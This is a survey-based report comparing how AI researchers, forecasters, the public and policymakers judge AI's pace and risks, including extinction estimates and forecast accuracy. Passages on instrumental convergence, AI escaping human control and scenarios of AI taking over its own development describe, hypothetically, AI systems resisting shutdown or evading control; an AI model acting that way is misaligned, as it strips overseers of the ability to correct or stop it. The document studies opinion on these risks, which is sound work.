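A team at University College London (UCL) carried out a much larger survey of researchers in June and July 2024. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first presented the results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers about risk with the views of the British public. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. The survey therefore counted scientists who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it, as experts. About three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations,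 and 81% were men.

The UCL team took its public responses from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics and reused the questions, so it compared researchers in 92 countries with British adults surveyed a year earlier. The difference in countries is less of a problem because the researchers based in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

Among the researchers, 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. The two groups were furthest apart on benefits: 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. When they picked harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among researchers.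 Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* also found that privacy ranked first for both US adults and a group of experts, although the experts were not a scientific sample.

Researchers can expect large benefits from AI and still take the risks seriously. In Bao, Calice and Brossard's (2025) survey of 2,352 AI scientists, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

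The UCL team also asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other kinds of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat.

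That conclusion goes too far. The question allowed only one worry, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks AI fraud is certain could reasonably write "fraud". The team also counted some closely related answers separately: 4.0% were about keeping AI under control and in line with human values, 2.0% about very advanced AI, and 1.0% about humans losing power to it. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4%, about the same share as malicious use, or somewhat less if some answers counted in several categories.

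Another 5.4% were most worried that non-experts misunderstand AI. The example the team quotes is about people who fail to see that current AI "is not intelligent", and a further 5.1% were most worried about hype. These researchers thought that outsiders overestimated AI, which is different from Gates's claim that they underestimate its risks. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, but those in companies were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much.

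The experts are also divided over which harms matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from 24 kinds of risk the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists, followed by concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

### A newer survey with gloomier experts

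The Pew and UCL surveys date from 2024, well before Gates began his warnings. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that found experts much less optimistic than the earlier surveys had. It compared 76 self-identified AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe. The researchers excluded practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5.

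Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI's effect on society was negative, and 51% expected it to be negative in the future. The public was still far more negative, at 83% and 77%. Practitioners were gloomier about the future than about the present, while the public was slightly less gloomy about it, but these differences are small for a survey of this size.

The contrast with Pew, where only 15% of experts expected a negative effect, could come from the later date, the European respondents, the wording or the small sample. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and 30% of their public sample worked in technology outside AI. Only a repeat of the same survey with the same recruitment would show whether experts have become more worried since 2024.

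### Why are experts less worried?

The simplest explanation is that experts know AI better and so find it less frightening, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Pew's survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults, and 61% of the experts who had used one found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the adults who had. But if knowledge were reassuring in general, experts would also worry less about bias and inaccurate information, and they don't. Among the studies that Brauner and colleagues review, Novozhilova and colleagues (2024) found that people with more technical competence trusted AI more, while Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people who were more educated and knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in it. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who did not.

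Self-interest may also explain why experts view AI more favorably than the public does. Experts' careers depend on AI, and three-quarters of those in Pew's survey expected to benefit from it personally. In the German study, experts thought it somewhat more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57% against 46%), but they rated the value of this outcome at 3%, while the public rated it at −34%. The experts were also less likely to think that AI threatened their own professional future, which could make it easier for them to see other people's job losses as progress.

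Yet a financial stake in AI companies cannot be the main reason for experts' optimism. In Pew's survey, university experts were only 8 points less optimistic than company experts, while experts as a whole were 39 points more optimistic than the public. Researchers also do not always side with the industry. In the UCL survey, 43% of researchers working in industry said companies should train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission. In another poll, 37% of the British public said the same, though a quarter had no opinion.

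Low response rates could mean that the experts who reply to surveys are unusually optimistic, but the direction of any bias is unclear. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers it analysed came from only 4.3% of the people it emailed. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a different survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys probably attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard", who could be either enthusiastic or worried about AI.

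The bias seems very unlikely to explain the whole gap in optimism. If only 17% of all US experts thought AI would be good for the country, the same share as in the public, the optimists would have to have replied at about six times the rate of other experts to make up 56% of respondents. The smaller gap on major harm is less secure, because it would disappear if the experts who thought such harm likely replied at a little under half the rate of the others.

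Someone who thinks AI is dangerous or useless is also less likely to spend years studying it, so AI researchers might have been more positive than average before they learned anything about AI. None of these surveys can rule this out, because they questioned each person only once. To test it, researchers would have to follow students from before they chose a subject. *What governs attitudes towards AI* identifies cultural values, including individualism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology, as important drivers of opinion, and these values could affect both a person's career and their view of AI.

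The demographic explanation is easier to test, at least for sex. Pew's percentages imply that about three-quarters of its experts were men. If half had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, the share who expected a positive effect on the country would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, closing only about 6 points of the 39-point gap with the public. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the general public (36% against 22%). Age and education could matter too. In the German study, the median age was about 37 for the experts and 51 for the public. A better study would compare AI researchers with, say, chemists or historians of similar age and education.

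Finally, the two groups may be thinking of different harms. This fits the results well, since experts and the public differ little on misinformation, bias and cybercrime but widely on jobs and human contact. When a question asks about "AI" in general, a truck driver may answer with his job in mind, and a researcher with a medical tool she is building.

Experts also gave lower ratings than the public when both groups judged the same specific danger, such as AI escaping human control, so the gap cannot be due only to the two groups having different harms in mind. The best-supported explanation is that experts expect much larger benefits and feel less exposed to some of the harms. It is still unclear how much of this comes from what experts know and how much from who chooses to work on AI.

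### What the gap means for Gates's claim

The public is more concerned about AI than AI researchers are and more likely to expect major harm, so by the researchers' standard it does not worry too little. This does not prove the public right, since neither group's view of a distant catastrophe has been tested. But if AI is as dangerous as Gates now believes, the experts who answered these surveys in 2024 underestimated the danger more than the public did.

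Gates has a better case on what AI can do. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts but only 19% of adults thought AI would already drive better than people who do it for a living. The German experts were also more confident than the public that AI would carry out medical diagnoses (79% against 47%) and teach students (67% against 24%) within ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* measures expected speed more directly. It asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and succeed 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 2037 among the public. So people can be more worried about AI than experts are and still expect it to improve more slowly.

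Contrary to this pattern, the German public was more inclined than the academics to think AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years (18% against −6%). People outside the field seem to expect less of AI as a practical tool but think it more likely to surpass human intelligence. It isn't obvious which of these views Gates would call underestimating AI.

These surveys do not test Gates's claim about executives. Pew's industry experts were people who had written or presented something at a conference, most of whom do not run an AI company. If ten chief executives had taken part, they would have made up 1% of the sample, so the results would have been almost the same however worried they were. Company leaders also see unreleased models and internal safety tests that other researchers do not. If surveyed, they might still give the answer they give investors, unless they trusted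 the survey to be anonymous.

Researchers' views can't be used as a proxy for those of AI lab heads either, because the two groups say different things in public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab heads' predictions of imminent superintelligence. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the industry's views by treating employees of AI companies as a separate group. But its industry and policy experts together numbered only 52, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), and employees may not know what their chief executives fear.

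## Risk estimates by researchers and forecasters, and how their forecasts have fared

Survey averages hide wide disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. When specialists differ this much, there is no single expert estimate against which to judge whether outsiders underestimate the risk. Many forecasts about the speed of AI progress can now be checked, and most predicted slower progress than occurred.

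### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered most of them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses from about 18,500 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent was given one of three questions about extinction, and nearly all were also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

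| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outdo people at every task | 5% | 9.0% |

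The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and the tenth says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. Scientific American described headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines used the median, but the extinction questions also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

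The figure in the second row of the table should not be higher than the one in the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. The group's answers are inconsistent, although no individual contradicted herself, since each person saw only one version of the question. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

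Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every *task*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. On the question about tasks, the format also affected the answer. Asking people to name a year for a given probability led to a 50% date 17 years away, while asking them to name a probability for a given year led to one 34 years away.

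Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their "5%" is still not a measurement. The survey does support the weaker conclusion that serious worry is common in the field. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

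The survey team kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers would not be more likely to reply, and its checks found no bias large enough to change the results much. Estimates were much higher in a group that had chosen to come because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a lightly adapted version of the first extinction question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the AI authors' figure.

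Among the AI authors, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. That is close to the opposite of what Gates says about outsiders, although someone can misunderstand the research and still be right to worry.

Researchers' views on the pace of AI may have changed since 2023. In a survey that year, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

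### Do the least worried experts know the arguments?

The disagreement may arise because many AI researchers have never studied the case for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies (10%). Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

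A third of them knew at most the name of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. And 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

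Field takes this to mean that better communication should start with the concepts, but the correlation does not show that learning them makes people worry. Someone already worried about AI has more reason to read about AI safety. Many of the terms also come from a community that formed around worry about AI, so familiarity with them is partly a measure of belonging to that community. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship. The most worried participants were also slightly *less* familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally argue that they don't know enough about how the technology works.

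Even so, the experts as a whole were less dismissive than the two clusters suggest. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including some of the 43% who thought that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to concern researchers.

The best evidence on whether experts' AI forecasts differ by discipline comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of these four groups, even though economists study how slowly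 new technologies usually change an economy.

The disagreement is instead within each group. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Knowing whether someone is an economist or a computer scientist therefore does little to help us predict what she expects from AI.

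### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts who disagreed would move closer together after discussing each other's arguments at length, with money at stake. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as 89 experts who studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 superforecasters, who had earned that name mostly by forecasting events, such as elections and wars, whose outcomes were known within a year or two.

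The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined a team from their own group, so that experts argued with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged the teams, and the two groups read and challenged each other's reasons.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts a last time.

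The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be answered early. For events in 2100 they needed another incentive, so they also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came close. This encourages people to understand views they reject. The organisers also rewarded explanations that helped others forecast better.

At the end, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3% among experts in the field and 0.38% among superforecasters. Leaving out seven people who said exactly zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds much.

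Months of discussion during the tournament achieved so little partly because the two groups' short-term forecasts were too similar for events to prove either side right by October. They disagreed about outcomes decades away.

They also had different starting points. A superforecaster usually starts from how often similar things have happened. No technology has wiped out humanity, so the estimate starts near zero and only strong evidence moves it. An AI specialist may start from an argument about what a system much smarter than people could do. An objection that seems decisive from one starting point may hardly matter from the other, and neither side can show that its starting point is correct.

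Superforecasters could also argue that people who choose to study AI risk were worried to begin with, and experts could reply that superforecasters lacked technical knowledge. Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* speculates that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology. If so, the 0.38% may reflect who took part as much as what good forecasters believe.

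### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned tests for language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth concerned gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

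| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Over all four events, the superforecasters averaged 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

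That comparison is harsh because it uses only the questions on which progress was fastest. Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Their tendency to underestimate progress was specific to AI, and it was stronger among superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

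The Institute also gave the questions to a sample of educated members of the public. The typical member of this group was about as accurate as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is weak evidence that outsiders know less about where AI is going, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The typical individual professional failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

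The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts made similar mistakes. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2050. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers, the median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

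A forecast that gives a 50% chance of success by 2054 also allows some chance of success by 2026, so a single early success does not refute it. But the researchers also estimated that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. These researchers publish the work that AI companies build on. If their forecast for mathematics was off by about 25 years, distance from the field alone cannot explain the public's errors.

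Todd, who has long written about AI's effects on society, compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with about 18 months of progress:

- LEAP's panellists predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Todd's own forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average in every group. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.
- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was again more optimistic than most. AI scored 94% by September.
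- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.
- Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

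This is the strongest evidence for Gates's claim about pace. People who run AI companies were closer to the truth than researchers, who were closer than everyone else. Company leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. But Todd's comparison is informal. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that something is coming soon has not given a probability, so choosing which remarks to score takes judgment. Leaders also gain from bold predictions whether or not they are accurate, and would probably have made them in a slower period too, so their record over 18 fast months doesn't show that they can tell fast periods from slow ones.

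### Who is catching up?

Since their earlier mistakes, experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than the public has. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

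The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in 2022, also changed their minds most. By spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median date was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050, for AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which both groups thought 80% likely, so they are partly forecasts of other forecasters' opinions.

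The public expects slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters do, but the gap is smaller for near-term forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups had underestimated the pace of progress by almost the same amount. But the public's median date for models reaching eight hours was at least seven years later than the other groups'. The public seems to accept that AI is improving now but to expect the improvement to slow down.

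One result contradicts the usual finding that the public expects more harm than experts do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports survey estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The most common guesses at the cause were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

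Pew's opposite result from 2024 may also be right, because the two surveys asked different questions. Pew left "major harm" undefined and offered answers such as "very likely", while LEAP named a threshold and asked for a probability. An expert may doubt that AI will do major harm to humanity but still think that a faulty system somewhere will almost certainly kill 50 people over 24 years. Experts may also have become more worried between 2024 and 2026. Either way, the LEAP result is the clearest case of outsiders giving a serious AI disaster a lower probability than specialists do.

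LEAP's public sample is weighted to resemble the US population, but it consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research, and they may be less practised at giving probabilities. Someone who has no idea may give a number below 50% to avoid committing to an answer. The question won't be settled for years unless such an event happens early. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031.

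### The revisions of late 2026

Forecasters who follow AI full-time have also had to revise their views, sometimes within months. The best known belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superhuman in 2027. The group's forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for this to happen, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later.

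At first, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

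In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

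All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, similarly moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

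AI Futures used several methods for its revision, and most of them gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods draw on overlapping evidence, mainly METR's report and Anthropic's accounts of how much AI helps its staff, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI Futures published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

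These revisions make it harder to say that only outsiders misjudge the pace of AI. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and forecasts AI timelines professionally, yet he was surprised within a single season. Such forecasters may differ from the public in how quickly they change their minds. They revise their forecasts every few months, while the views of the public in LEAP had barely moved in nine months. Specialists also disagree widely with each other. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert expected AI that could do most office work in about 2050, and by November the AI Futures Project thought something more powerful might well exist by the end of 2027. Policymakers could cite experts in support of either date.

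### From speed to danger

Does someone who underestimates the pace of AI also underestimate its danger? The link can be written as a formula. If *r* is the chance of rapid progress, the total chance of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = *r* × P(catastrophe if progress is rapid) + (1 − *r*) × P(catastrophe if progress is slow).

LEAP's 2026 survey asked experts for both conditional probabilities of a catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if it remains a capable assistant. Leaving out the intermediate scenarios makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

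An official who accepts these two figures and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the total risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the events of 2026 persuaded her that rapid progress was 80% likely, her estimate would rise to 8.4%. A colleague who thinks AI is far less dangerous might put the risk at 0.5% if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it is slow. The same change of mind about progress would raise his estimate from 0.18% to 0.42%. Both estimates more than double, but his is still one-twentieth of hers.

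Errors about speed therefore matter, but they can't account for most of the disagreement about catastrophe. The median expert's estimate is five times as high assuming rapid progress as it is assuming slow progress. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of nearly eight on extinction, and individuals differed by far more. Most of that gap must come from different views about what powerful AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

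The AI Impacts surveys are consistent with this. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their median answer to the main extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. That question had no deadline, so a catastrophe in 2060 counted as much as one in 2047. But faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, and if respondents had given much weight to that, their estimates should have gone up.

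In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. But accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, some of them about hydrogen and nuclear weapons rather than AI, so the analysis could have missed a real link. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold has lost credibility on the pace of AI but has not yet been shown wrong about extinction, because an AI can win a mathematics medal without having goals of its own or being able to resist being switched off.

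Still, people who expect slow progress have less reason to act soon. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and those who agreed also tended to think the risks were overstated. If such AI arrives sooner than they expect, that argument for waiting fails, even if the risk is small. LEAP's forecasters, optimists and pessimists alike, said that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI alignment, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

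Forecasts of lesser harms will show sooner whether experts predict harm any better than they predict the pace of AI progress. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion by 2031. Fraud has causes other than AI, and victims don't always report it, but reported losses well above $70 billion would mean that the experts had underestimated this harm as well as the pace of AI progress.

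## What surveys and interviews show about policymakers

Policymakers are harder to survey than researchers or the public. There are few of them, they have little time, and their staff often answer their email. Most existing surveys are small, several years old, or both. They show that officials took many of AI's harms seriously well before Gates began his warnings, but often felt they knew too little to act.

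### Local officials, legislators and MPs

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to help innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most wanted government oversight, including rules on data privacy, AI-related unemployment, and safety and fairness. Democrats supported regulation more strongly, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys.

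State legislators have more power over AI companies than local officials do. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that these risks would not be too difficult to address. 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait. Nearly all (96%) supported the careful management of AI, but this is weak evidence of concern because few politicians would say they opposed it.

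About 2% of the invited legislators responded, and they could see from the invitation that the survey was about AI policy. If concerned legislators were three times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 47% rather than the survey's 73%. The sample resembled the full population of legislators in sex, chamber and years in office, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. That resemblance doesn't show how interested in AI the other 98% were.

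At least one survey of British MPs had a better sample. In May 2023, the polling company YouGov questioned 108 MPs, chosen to represent the House of Commons, for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. DIGIT reported that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI making decisions about credit scores and insurance premiums.

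Only 6% of the MPs thought that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, with almost no difference between Conservative and Labour members, according to Carter in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. Verdict reported that 69% lacked confidence in them. These figures predate the 2024 general election, which replaced about half of the Commons.

The surveys from 2026 cover policymakers' use of AI more than their fears about it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll in March that 40 of Ohio's 132 state legislators answered. Most respondents used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. In Washington, the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and other opinion formers between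 February and April. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

AI also came first among 18 issues in the same survey, at 51%, ahead of cryptocurrencies (34%) and healthcare costs (27%), according to Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*. Policymakers in Washington are clearly paying attention to AI, but they may be doing so because they fear cyberattacks or because they want data centres in their districts.

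Gates's complaint that neither US party is "very knowledgeable" fits what many officials say about themselves. But an MP who admits she doesn't understand AI could underestimate its risk, or might well overestimate it. None of these surveys tested what officials know, for example by asking which tasks current models can do. They support the claim that many policymakers feel ill-informed, but they don't show whether policymakers underestimate the risk.

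### National security officials

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a survey of people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 111 of the 350 Americans invited completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions. Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, some of them as generals, under secretaries or White House officials.

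They ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Of the respondents, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems tied at 39% with people gradually handing over decisions to those systems. The 272 experts who picked their top three risks for 2025 to 2030 also put weapons and cyberattacks first and disinformation near the top. The experts chose from a different list and their question wasn't about national security, so it makes sense to compare only the order, not the percentages.

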